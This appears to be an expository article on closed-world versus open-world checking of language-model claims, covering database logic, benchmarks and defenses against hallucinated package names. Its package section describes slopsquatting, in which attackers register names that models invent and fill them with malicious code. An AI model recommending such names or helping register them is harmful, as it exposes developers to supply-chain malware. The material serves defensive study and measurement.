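# Closed-World Verification of Language Model Claims and Its Failure Modes

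## Closed-world and open-world checking

Language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Some false statements, called fabrications, describe things that do not exist, such as a software package that nobody has published or an article that no journal has printed. Others give a wrong detail about a real thing. To catch these errors automatically, developers split a model's output into claims, which are single checkable statements, and compare each claim with an outside body of information.

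Checkers often find no match for a claim, and they differ in how they handle this. A closed-world checker accepts a claim only if it is on an allowlist, a curated and finite list of entries, and treats everything else as false. An open-world checker looks for evidence for and against the claim and can answer "unknown". Closed-world checking takes little computation and is strict, so an invented package name passes only if it happens to match an entry. But it also rejects true claims that are missing from the list, an error called false rejection. The opposite error, accepting a false claim, is called false acceptance. Logicians and database researchers worked out the distinction between closed-world and open-world reasoning in the 1970s, when they had to decide how to interpret a missing record.

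### What a missing entry means

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers questions about paracetamol, the common painkiller, and a pharmacist has approved five sentences for it:

1. Paracetamol relieves pain.
2. Paracetamol reduces fever.
3. An overdose of paracetamol damages the liver.
4. Acetylcysteine treats an overdose of paracetamol.
5. Paracetamol is not an opioid.

The chatbot now tells a patient that paracetamol can cause serious skin reactions. This is true, though the reactions are rare, and nothing on the list covers it.

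Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a report that appeared as a book chapter in 1978, gave the closed-world assumption its formal statement. As a rule it reads:

If the knowledge base does not entail p, infer not-p.

Here p is a plain positive statement about named things, and a base entails p when p follows logically from its contents. Reiter's example was an airline database. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. The motive was convenience, because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Reiter also described a small school with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. A full record would need eight negative facts as well, which the closed-world rule lets people leave out. But Reiter stressed that the rule "presumes total knowledge about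 the domain being represented".

The open-world assumption drops that presumption. A claim is true if the base entails it, false if the base entails its negation, and unknown otherwise. For the hospital's list the two assumptions give these verdicts:

| Claim | In fact | Closed-world verdict | Open-world verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol reduces fever | true | true | true |
| Paracetamol can cause serious skin reactions | true | false | unknown |
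| Paracetamol cures malaria | false | false | unknown |
| Paracetamol is an opioid | false | false | false |

The open-world checker can reject the last claim only because the pharmacist wrote down a negative fact. Most large knowledge bases hold only positive statements, and Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that the open-world assumption can never yield the answer "no" over such a base. The closed-world rule has the opposite problem. Their sample entry for Marie Curie lists her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics but omits her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the rule would reject two well-known facts about her.

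The table also shows that both approaches accept the same claim. Reiter proved that this holds in general for single positive statements, provided that the base stays consistent under the closed-world rule. Closed-world checking therefore accepts no additional positive claims, and the two approaches differ only on claims that the base does not support.

### Failed proofs, contradictions and second thoughts

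A base can contain rules as well as facts. Suppose the pharmacist adds that remedy K, a cold medicine, contains paracetamol, and that an overdose of any product containing paracetamol damages the liver. The claim "an overdose of K damages the liver" matches no entry, but it follows from these two. A checker for such a base must therefore try to prove a claim from the entries before reporting it missing.

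Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, turned this into a procedure that infers not-P if every possible proof of P fails. A plain list lookup is the simplest case, since without rules the only possible proof is a matching entry. Clark justified the inference by reading the base as a set of complete definitions. If the only rules for a statement *a* are "*a* if *b*₁" up to "*a* if *b*ₙ", the completed base contains "*a* if and only if *b*₁ or … or *b*ₙ". A statement with no rules becomes equivalent to "false".

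Failure here means that the search has ended without finding a proof. A textbook treatment, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, gives the example of a knowledge base whose only rule is "*p* if *p*". A search for a proof of *p* runs forever, and the completion, "*p* if and only if *p*", holds whether *p* is true or false, so a sound procedure should not conclude not-*p*. Reiter's rule would conclude it, because the base does not entail *p*. In practice, when a query times out, the checker has found no proof but has not established that none exists.

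A different problem arises when the base records an alternative. Suppose its only record of K's inactive ingredients is that the tablets contain lactose or mannitol. The base does not entail that they contain lactose, or that they contain mannitol, so the closed-world rule infers that they contain neither, which contradicts the record. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a checker reasoning from this base could then accept any claim. Reiter gave the abstract version of this example and proved that the contradiction cannot occur in a consistent Horn base, where each statement asserts at most one positive thing. Horn bases include lists of plain facts and if-then rules with a single positive conclusion. An ordinary allowlist therefore avoids the contradiction, but a base that stores "born in 1912 or 1913" can produce it.

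Closed-world checking is also non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact to the list can reverse an earlier verdict. In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls monotony. If the checker rejects the claim about skin reactions and the pharmacist then adds the sentence to the list, the checker will accept the same claim, although nothing about the drug has changed. An open-world checker would move from "unknown" to "true" without retracting anything it had asserted. Readers therefore need the date of the list to interpret a closed-world rejection later.

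### Two names for one thing, and records with blanks

Paracetamol is called acetaminophen in the United States. A chatbot that writes "acetaminophen reduces fever" makes the same claim as the second sentence on the pharmacist's list, but a checker that compares strings will not find a match. Such a checker relies on the unique name assumption, that different names always refer to different things, which is often implicit in database systems. Combined with the closed-world rule, this assumption causes the checker to reject a true claim, because the lookup fails and the checker infers that acetaminophen does not reduce fever. The assumption also produces wrong counts. If a register lists a tablet's ingredients as paracetamol, acetaminophen and caffeine, the tablet appears to contain three substances when it contains two.

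Without the assumption that different names refer to different things, a checker cannot infer anything from a mismatch of names. OWL, the standard language for web ontologies, does not make this assumption. Its users must state whether two names refer to the same thing or to different things, and where nobody has done so, the question stays open. In practice, a closed-world checker needs a table of synonyms or a looser matching rule to decide whether a claim and an entry express the same thing. Looser matching can cause the opposite error, treating different things as the same, since a brand name may stand for different ingredients in different countries.

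Records with blanks call for a more careful notion of what a base supports. Suppose the field for the strength of a tablet is empty, but the manufacturer makes only tablets of 325 and 500 milligrams. The record then has two completions, meaning full databases compatible with it. "The tablet contains at least 300 milligrams" holds in both. "The tablet contains 500 milligrams" holds in one, and "the tablet contains 1,000 milligrams" in neither. Database theorists call an answer certain if it holds in every completion. For a query Q on an incomplete database D:

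certain answers = the intersection of Q(D′) over all completions D′ of D

Under this definition, an open-world check returns true if the claim holds in every completion, false if it fails in every completion, and unknown if it holds in some and fails in others. The definition also handles lactose and mannitol without contradiction, because "lactose or mannitol" is certain even though neither ingredient is certain on its own. The completions of an open-world list include every consistent way of adding facts, so the claim about skin reactions is unknown.

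Real databases only approximate this. SQL, the standard query language, marks a blank with a special value called null, and *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) reports earlier work showing that its treatment of nulls is neither sound nor complete for certain answers. It is incomplete because a query for tablets whose strength either equals 500 or differs from 500 omits a record with a blank strength, although that record satisfies the condition in every completion. It is unsound because, if one batch number is blank in a list of recalled batches, a "not exists" query for batches with no match on the list can return the batch that the blank stands for. A developer may therefore believe that the checker distinguishes "absent" from "unknown" when the query it runs treats them the same.

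### Rejecting a claim or withholding it

After a failed lookup, a checker can mark the claim as false or withhold it without a verdict. The two responses are easy to confuse because the user doesn't see the claim in either case. Withholding the claim about skin reactions deprives a patient with a rash of a useful warning, but it doesn't commit the hospital to an error, as marking the claim false would.

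Negated claims show the difference. Reiter's rule infers the negation of any positive statement that is missing from the list. Applied to the pharmacist's list, it accepts "paracetamol does not cause skin reactions" as true because the list lacks the positive version. This false acceptance is dangerous. A designer can prevent it by making the checker refuse every sentence that is not on the list, negated or not. The checker then refuses both "paracetamol can cause skin reactions" and "paracetamol cannot cause skin reactions". Since these claims contradict each other, the two refusals cannot both mean "false". A refusal under this cruder rule can only mean that the claim is unverified, and a designer who adopts the rule should label its output that way.

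The right response depends on whether the source is complete, and language models do not reliably use that information even when they have it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this. One scenario states that a service has passed its unit tests and that a service may deploy if it has passed its tests and has approval, but it does not state whether this service has approval. Whether the service may deploy is unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. Under a local version of the closed-world rule, it is false only if the prompt declares that kind of statement complete. Each of the 320 scenarios appears under all three rules with the facts unchanged, for a total of 960 questions.

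Six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta had overall accuracies from 71% to 99.9%. On the 192 scenarios where the right answer depends on the rule, the models answered correctly under all three rules in 18% to 99% of scenarios. Overall accuracy is higher because many questions have the same answer under every rule, so a program that always applies one rule scores 70% overall but gets none of the 192 scenarios fully right. The usual mistake was to answer "unknown" when the record was complete according to the prompt. Mistral Medium 3.5, with 96% overall accuracy, gave the required "false" in only 57% of such cases under the local rule.

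The models made the same mistake when choosing an action. In a version where "false" means deny and "unknown" means ask for more information, five of the six models asked in between 21% and 46% of the cases that called for denial. When the evidence came from one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash made the reverse error in about 30% of the relevant cases, treating a claim's absence from the partial source as proof that it was false. All the questions come from templates, so the figures measure how well models follow a stated rule, not how they perform in deployed systems. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear. A designer who needs a closed-world verdict would still do better to compute it in code than to ask a model to apply the rule.

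### Existence, truth and support

A checker can test whether a drug exists, whether a statement about the drug is true, or whether a particular leaflet supports the statement. These are separate tests, and users may believe the checker has run one when it has run another.

Closed lists work best for checking whether something exists, especially when an entry in the list creates the fact. A medicine, for example, has a licence because a regulator granted and recorded one. Razniewski and colleagues give similar cases in which the closed-world assumption is reasonable, such as a company's database of its own employees and orders, or student status at a university where becoming a student requires formal registration. Apart from delays and clerical errors, a missing entry in these records usually means that the fact does not hold. A medicine's side effects, however, are biological and occur whether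 or not anyone records them, and lists of them lag behind what doctors observe.

Passing an existence check shows that the thing named in a claim exists, but little else. Checking names against a drug register would catch an invented drug called "paracetavol", but it would miss the false claim that "paracetamol cures malaria", because paracetamol is in the register.

Support describes how a claim relates to a particular document, not whether the claim is true. An outdated leaflet may support a dose that doctors now consider unsafe, while a true claim may go unsupported because the leaflet covers something else. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it, uses the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". Its instructions to the judging model allow "refuted" only where the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible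 with the claim. If the evidence does not mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". The project states this rule explicitly and gives three worked examples, because a judge without the rule treats missing evidence as refutation and so inflates the count of false claims. A model asked to check facts may therefore use closed-world reasoning without being told to.

### Other uses of the two terms

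Research on claim verification sometimes uses "closed-world" and "open-world" for rules with only two outcomes. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed-world verifier as one that accepts a claim if the evidence supports every part of it and rejects it otherwise. Its open-world verifier rejects a claim if the evidence contradicts it and accepts it otherwise. Under the open-world rule, the hospital's checker would accept both the claim about skin reactions and the claim about malaria, because nothing on the list contradicts either. This rule accepts a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, whereas the open-world assumption in logic leaves it undecided.

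Liu and colleagues tested whether models check every part of a claim. Existing tests usually make a claim false by altering its most prominent element, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model can do well by checking that element alone. Liu and colleagues wrote false claims in which the evidence supports the prominent element and the error is in a less obvious relation, often one that emerges only from combining several pieces of evidence. All eight proprietary models rejected fewer of these claims than of the usual kind. On claims about scientific charts, with roughly 200 of each type, the rejection rate fell from 92.5% to 87.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 87.3% to 60.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. When instructed to apply the strict rule, Gemini rejected more false claims but also more true ones, and its results stayed on the same trade-off curve, so the instruction changed its threshold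 for accepting claims without improving its ability to combine evidence.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, uses "closed world" to mean that a model's training data match the situations in which people later use it. In an open world, that match is not guaranteed. This sense is unrelated to lookups, and a footnote in the paper distinguishes it from the logical closed-world assumption. Either can hold without the other, since patients may ask the hospital's chatbot the kind of question it was trained on while the pharmacist's list is half empty, or ask something wholly new about a complete register. Xu's conclusion that errors are inevitable in an open world applies to systems that generalize from examples, which exact lookup in a list does not do. Theorems about what a checker can detect also start from different premises.

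### How often the verdicts are right

The reliability of a closed-world checker depends on three quantities. Let t be the share of a model's claims that are true. Let c be the share of those true claims that the list contains and the matching rule finds. Let m be the share of false claims that the checker wrongly matches to an entry.

The checker accepts true claims at the rate tc and false ones at the rate (1−t)m. Precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, is therefore:

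precision = tc / (tc + (1−t)m)

It rejects false claims at the rate (1−t)(1−m) and true ones at the rate t(1−c), so the share of rejected claims that really are false is:

share of rejections that are right = (1−t)(1−m) / ((1−t)(1−m) + t(1−c))

With t = 0.9, c = 0.95 and m = 0.02, 900 of 1,000 claims are true and 100 are false. The checker accepts 855 of the true claims and rejects 45. It accepts 2 of the false claims and rejects 98. Of the 857 accepted claims, 855 (99.8%) are true. Of the 143 rejected claims, 98 (about 69%) are false and 45 (about 31%) are true, even though the checker rejects only 5% of true claims.

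| t | c | m | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 69% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 97.9% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 99.98% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 97.8% | 90% |

The first three rows use the same list and matching rule but different models. As the model improves, a rejection becomes weaker evidence of error, because there are fewer false claims to catch while the list still misses the same fraction of true ones. In the fourth row, the list misses half of the true claims. Precision hardly changes, so a team that measures only the accepted claims will not notice that more than four in five rejections are wrong. The last row loosens the matching rule. Per 1,000 claims, false rejections fall from 45 to 9 and false acceptances rise from 2 to 20.

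A rejected claim is more likely false than true only when (1−t)(1−m) exceeds t(1−c). With m = 0.02, this requires c above 89% when t = 0.9 and above 99% when t = 0.99. Below those levels, most rejected claims are true, so withholding them without a verdict is more accurate than labeling them "false", though the true claims are still lost.

Of the three quantities, c is the easiest to misjudge. It is the share of the model's true claims that the checker accepts, counting each fact as often as the model states it. Coverage, which Razniewski and colleagues call recall, is the share of all true claims in the domain that the list contains, counting each fact once. Matching failures lower c: if the list contains 98% of the true claims the model makes and the matching rule finds 97% of those, c is about 95%. But c can still be much higher than coverage if users mostly ask about facts on the list.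 Five sentences are a tiny fraction of what pharmacologists know about paracetamol, but they may answer most patients' questions if patients ask almost only about pain, fever and overdose. The checker's log doesn't distinguish rejected truths from rejected falsehoods, so estimating c requires looking up a sample of the rejections elsewhere.

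## Restricting package names to a registry list

Package names suit closed-world checking because programmers publish a package, which is a bundle of reusable code, by adding it to a registry. Python programmers use the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript programmers use npm. Anyone can fetch a package with a command such as "pip install numpy", which fails if PyPI has no package with that name.

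Language models often recommend packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and extracted 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were missing from the relevant registry. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for five newer models.

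Many of these invented names recur when the prompt is repeated. When Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages on npm.

This repetition lets an attacker ask a model common coding questions, note which missing packages it recommends, and register malicious code under those names. A later user who follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025. Harmless trials show that people and programs do install such packages. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a package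 under huggingface-cli, a name models often invent, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. According to the security company Aikido, the invented npm name react-codeshift had spread to 237 code repositories before a researcher registered it.

### Blocking a name while the model writes it

The simplest defense looks up each name after the model has finished and rejects any not on the registry's list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system of the same name that applies the list during generation, so that an unlisted name never appears in an install command.

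PackMonitor uses constrained decoding. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short strings of characters, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break a given rule to zero and chooses among the rest. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* that this requires access to the full set of probabilities at every step. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a customer who uses a model through a commercial service may not.

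PackMonitor works as follows:

1. Before any user arrives, it compiles the package list into an automaton, a network of states joined by single characters. Reading a name means following its characters from the start state. If a state has no link for the next character, no listed name continues that way. States where a listed name is complete are marked as accepting.
2. While the model writes, a parser separates prose from code, and install commands from other lines of code. The mask stays off until the parser recognizes "pip install".
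3. At each step inside a package name, PackMonitor finds the set A(s) of tokens whose characters all have a path from the current state s. A tree of the model's vocabulary lets tokens with the same beginning share this work.
4. It removes every other token and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is:

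p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A(s)) if v is in A(s), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the list contains only numpy, protobuf and requests. A user wants Python code that reads Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, and the model has just written "pip install". The right name on PyPI is protobuf, but the model's most likely continuation is google-protobuf, the name of the JavaScript version according to Google's *Protocol Buffers* page on npm. In this example, the next token is "google" with probability 0.70, "proto" with 0.20, "requests" with 0.06, "num" with 0.03 and "flask" with 0.01.

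No listed name begins with g or f, so the mask removes "google" and "flask". The other three probabilities add up to 0.29, and dividing by that sum gives 0.69 for "proto", 0.21 for "requests" and 0.10 for "num". After "proto", the automaton allows only "buf" and then the end of the name. The command therefore installs the right package about 69% of the time. The other 31% of the time it installs requests or numpy, neither of which reads the format. Blocking flask is also a false rejection, because flask is a real package that this short list omits.

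### Results on five models

Liu, Liu and colleagues compiled 706,618 package names from PyPI and tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The coding tasks came from HFuzzer, a testing program in which a second model keeps writing tasks designed to provoke invented names. Each model went through 1,000 iterations with each defense. The defenses compared with PackMonitor included retrieval, which adds information about real packages to the prompt, and self-refinement, in which the model reviews and corrects its own answer. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that were not on the list, and the generation time with PackMonitor as a multiple of the normal time.

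| Model | No defense | Retrieval | Self-refinement | PackMonitor | Time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 0 | 1.13 |
| CodeLlama | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 0 | 1.08 |

The extra time ranged from 0.06 seconds per answer for Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. It was this low because PackMonitor builds the automaton once and stores it. Building it for 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, while loading the stored copy takes 0.08 seconds. Without the stored copy, answers took 2.8 to 6.2 times as long as normal.

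Fine-tuning, or further training on answers without invented names, was the strongest single defense that Spracklen and colleagues tried. On their coding tasks, it cut the rate of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama. Liu, Liu and colleagues report 0% for PackMonitor on the same tasks, which they used because the fine-tuned models often failed to follow HFuzzer's output format. Their figures for the original and fine-tuned models exactly match those Spracklen and colleagues published. If they reused those figures, the comparison mixes two package lists, since Spracklen and colleagues checked names against PyPI as of January 2024.

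Fine-tuning also reduced the models' general coding ability. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder solved 72.6% of them before fine-tuning and 45.7% after. With PackMonitor, all five models' scores stayed exactly the same.

However, HumanEval probably never activates the mask, because its problems ask for a single Python function, and a correct answer does not need an install command. The researchers ran this test at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, so the text is unchanged if the mask stays off. The identical scores show that the parser does not mistake ordinary code for an install command, but not whether programs still work after the mask has changed a package name. Testing that would require problems that need outside packages, and a harness that installs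 the packages listed in the model's output and then runs the program.

### What membership in the list guarantees

The zeros in the table follow from the design, because the mask and the metric use the same list, so any name the mask allows counts as valid. The experiment therefore tests the software, since a figure above zero would have meant a bug in the parser or the mask. The automaton guarantees that if the parser recognizes an install command and the model finishes writing a name in it, that name is on the list.

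Liu, Liu and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on a correct and complete list. A correct list contains only real packages, so the model cannot install a fabricated one, and a complete list ensures that the mask never blocks a real one. An incomplete list still prevents fabrication, but the mask will reject any real package that is missing from it. Every list taken from PyPI becomes incomplete as programmers publish new packages, and it lacks companies' internal packages from the start. Nesbitt gives the example of a company with a package called acme-utils on its own private registry. With a mask built from PyPI alone, a model could not write an install command for acme-utils, even if the user had named it in the question. An operator can add such names to the list by hand.

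The guarantee also covers only part of what a model writes. Spracklen and colleagues found install commands in about 7% of their outputs and had to ask the models which packages the rest of the code required. PackMonitor does not check packages mentioned in prose or import lines, and Liu, Liu and colleagues say they have not yet covered requirements files or coding agents that install packages themselves.

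Import lines would need a different matching rule. A Python program that uses the package opencv-python contains the line "import cv2". Raj and Sahu (2026) give this example in *Names Can Hurt*, and their detector translates between the two kinds of name. Modules that come with Python, such as os and json, are not on PyPI under any name, so a registry list alone would reject them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting these modules as invented raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

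A model can name a real package and then call a function or set an option that the package lacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reports that constrained decoding for library functions and options reduced invented features by 0.7 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. Package names are easier to constrain because a single flat list shows which ones exist.

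### Malicious packages on the list

Spracklen and colleagues reject list filtering as a defense against slopsquatting because an attacker can register a name that a model invented, which puts it on the list and gets it past the filter. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, so registering requires little more than an email address. The same objection applies to PackMonitor, since its mask permits every listed name. Updating the list, as Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend, adds new legitimate packages and also any that attackers have registered since the last update. An old snapshot excludes recent malicious packages, but also recent legitimate ones.

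How much this matters depends on how many invented names attackers register. Churilov checked 2,282 names that models had invented in April 2026 and found that 25, about 1%, had been registered by early November, at least one with malware. Researchers may have reserved some of the others. A list refreshed in November would still have blocked about 99% of the names. But attackers can choose the names that models repeat most often, so the share of risky installations could be higher than 1%. Churilov also found that the models still recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had hosted malware before removing it.

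A shorter list would make an attack harder. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages, such as the most popular ones, more effective than the full registry, but they call it blunt and note that it needs constant upkeep. It would also block many obscure but sound packages. Raj and Sahu keep the full registry, but a name found there must also pass a classifier that uses ten features of the package's name and registry record.

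### Listed names that are wrong for the task

Once a model has written "pip install", PackMonitor's mask forces it to produce some name from the list. If the model was about to write an invented name, the mask replaces it with a listed one, and generation continues without a warning to the user. When a lookup fails in a finished text, a checker can instead mark the claim false or withhold it.

The replacement can be worse than the three-name example suggests, because the mask permits any token that can still lead to a listed name. Suppose the list also includes google-auth, a real package for logging in to Google's services. Of the 0.70 probability for "google", 0.69 would have gone to google-protobuf and 0.01 to google-auth, and the other tokens lead only to the names they begin. The mask now permits "google", and once the model chooses it, the only name it can complete is google-auth.

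| Name | Model's own probability | Masked, three names | Masked, four names | Model's own probabilities, rescaled over the four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google-protobuf | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| google-auth | 0.01 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| protobuf | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| requests | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| numpy | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| flask | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding one legitimate entry cuts the chance of getting the right package from 69% to 20%. If the system compared whole names and kept the model's preferences among the listed ones, it would choose protobuf two times in three (last column). PyPI contains many names that begin with "google-", so the real list resembles the four-name case.

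*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the same distortion with a simpler example. A model gives equal probability to all binary strings of length five, and a grammar permits the 16 strings that start with 1 and only one string that starts with 0. Each of the 17 permitted strings should then have probability 1/17. Masking token by token instead gives the string that starts with 0 a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first token half the time and the grammar then permits only one continuation.

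Liu, Liu and colleagues did not measure how often PackMonitor substitutes a wrong package, but their counts suggest that the mask can do more than replace invented names. CodeLlama recommended 941 listed packages and 63 invented ones without the mask, and 1,514 packages, all listed, with it. One-for-one replacement would have given about 1,004. They describe the totals as comparable across models, which is true of the other four, but do not explain CodeLlama's increase.

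Djire and colleagues, who did not test PackMonitor, show that a recommended package can exist without being useful for the task. For each coding task, they built a reference set of up to ten real packages whose descriptions were most similar to that of the package the task was based on. Across eight small models and several defenses, an average of only 13% to 15% of the recommended names were in this set, although most of the names existed. The measure is strict, since a general-purpose package can be useful even if its description is not similar. A model that recommends only real packages could still score close to zero.

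A wrong but listed package can be harder to notice than an invented one. If nobody has registered google-protobuf on PyPI, the install command fails at once, which shows the user that the name is wrong. The command for google-auth succeeds, and the program breaks later, when it tries to read the data. A developer could still warn the user by recording each case in which the mask removed the model's most probable token and marking the name as a substitute. If a programmer judged a sample of these records, the developer could also estimate the missing error rate.

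## Lists that go out of date: package names and answer keys

A list that was correct and complete when it was copied becomes less so as the world changes. Registries gain and lose packages every day, and the answer to a question such as "Which country has the most people?" occasionally changes. A closed-world checker with an old copy, or snapshot, rejects claims that have since become true and accepts claims that are no longer true. Researchers have measured these errors in the package lists used to count how often models invent packages and in the answer keys used to grade models' factual knowledge.

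### Rechecking the same answers against live registries

In April 2026 Churilov gave five models the 39,969 programming prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had published, and kept 199,840 answers. The first three versions of his paper counted a package name as invented if it was missing from static lists from 2025. The fourth version, from November 2026, checked the same answers against the live PyPI and npm registries instead.

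The new check works as follows:

1. A program extracts package names from install commands and import lines. It discards fragments of file paths, names that the registries' rules forbid, and import names that belong to real packages.
2. It looks up each remaining name in two ways. For PyPI it uses two separate interfaces of the registry, and for npm it uses the registry and deps.dev, another package database.
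3. It repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later.
4. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups report that no such package exists. If a server fails or the methods disagree, the verdict is "unknown".
5. If the package exists, the program compares its creation date with the time at which the model wrote the name. A package created later does not make the earlier answer correct.

The "unknown" verdict keeps a failed query from being counted as proof that a package is absent. Only 21 of the 2,464 names that reached the live check were marked unknown. Some of these were malicious packages that PyPI had removed along with their creation dates, so Churilov could not tell whether they existed when the model named them.

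The recheck covered only names flagged using the old lists, so it could clear a real package that the lists lacked but could not catch a deleted package that they still contained. Data from Spracklen and colleagues suggest that this gap is small. Of the 76,489 distinct Python names that their models hallucinated, only 133 matched any of the 12,871 packages they found had disappeared from PyPI.

### Mismatched names cost more than old lists

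The live check lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In the table, a mention is one appearance of a package name in an answer. The middle columns show why Churilov withdrew flags.

| Model | Flagged before | Import name of a real package | Package already existed | Name no registry accepts | Unknown or other | Flagged after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
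| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,394 | 189 | 51 | 44 | 12 | 1,098 | 4.62% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,866 | 202 | 63 | 169 | 25 | 1,407 | 5.41% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,974 | 207 | 77 | 49 | 16 | 1,625 | 5.80% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,531 | 164 | 63 | 36 | 17 | 1,251 | 5.89% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,190 | 144 | 45 | 7 | 12 | 982 | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| All five | 7,955 | 906 | 299 | 305 | 82 | 6,363 | | |

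Of the 1,592 flags that Churilov withdrew, 906 (57%) were correct import names, such as cv2 for opencv-python. Only 299 (19%) were packages that the old lists had missed. Updating the lists would not have fixed the larger error, because the matching rule compared import names with package names.

Counting distinct names reverses the order, with 161 existing packages missing from the lists and only 54 import names. Each import name appeared about 17 times on average, and each missing package about twice. The mismatch is therefore easy to fix, since a table of 54 synonyms removes more than half of the false flags. Churilov's table covers about 1,157 import names, and he notes that rarer ones still count as invented. He also keeps any name that appears at least once in an install command, because the command installs whatever package has exactly that name.

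Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, also found that the measured rate of invented packages depends heavily on synonyms. Once they matched known import names to the corresponding packages, the rate for modern coding models on ordinary programming tasks was near zero.

After the correction, all five of Churilov's models do better than the 2024 average for commercial models, which was 5.2% in the tests by Spracklen and colleagues. Four of the five had looked worse than that average before the correction. None beats the best commercial model in the 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%.

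The 2024 figures have not had the same correction, so small differences between the years mean little. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, because attackers might already have registered some of the invented names. Errors in the matching rule could instead make the rates too high.

### The date on which a name must exist

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) classes an invented package as a "relative" hallucination, which is false now but could become true. An "absolute" hallucination, such as a program that decides the halting problem, will stay false. Whether a relative hallucination counts as false depends on the date used to check it, and researchers use different dates.

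Churilov uses the moment of generation. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training data end, and counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after that date. A simple lookup uses the day of the check. Suppose a model's training data end in June 2025, it answers a question in April 2026, and a researcher checks the answer in November 2026:

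| Package first registered | Judged at knowledge cutoff | Judged at generation | Judged at check |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | real | real | real |
| January 2026 | invented | real | real |
| August 2026 | invented | invented | real |
| Never | invented | invented | invented |

The cutoff rule tests whether the model could have learned the name from its training data, so it treats a correct name for the January 2026 package as a lucky guess. The generation rule tests whether the answer was right when the model gave it. Using the list from the day of the check helps someone about to install the package, but it is a poor way to measure models, because the measured rate of invented names falls whenever somebody registers one, even though the model has not changed.

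### When somebody registers an invented name

The August 2026 package in the table is the dangerous case because an attacker may have created it. Of the 25 packages that people later registered under the invented names in Churilov's study, one carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

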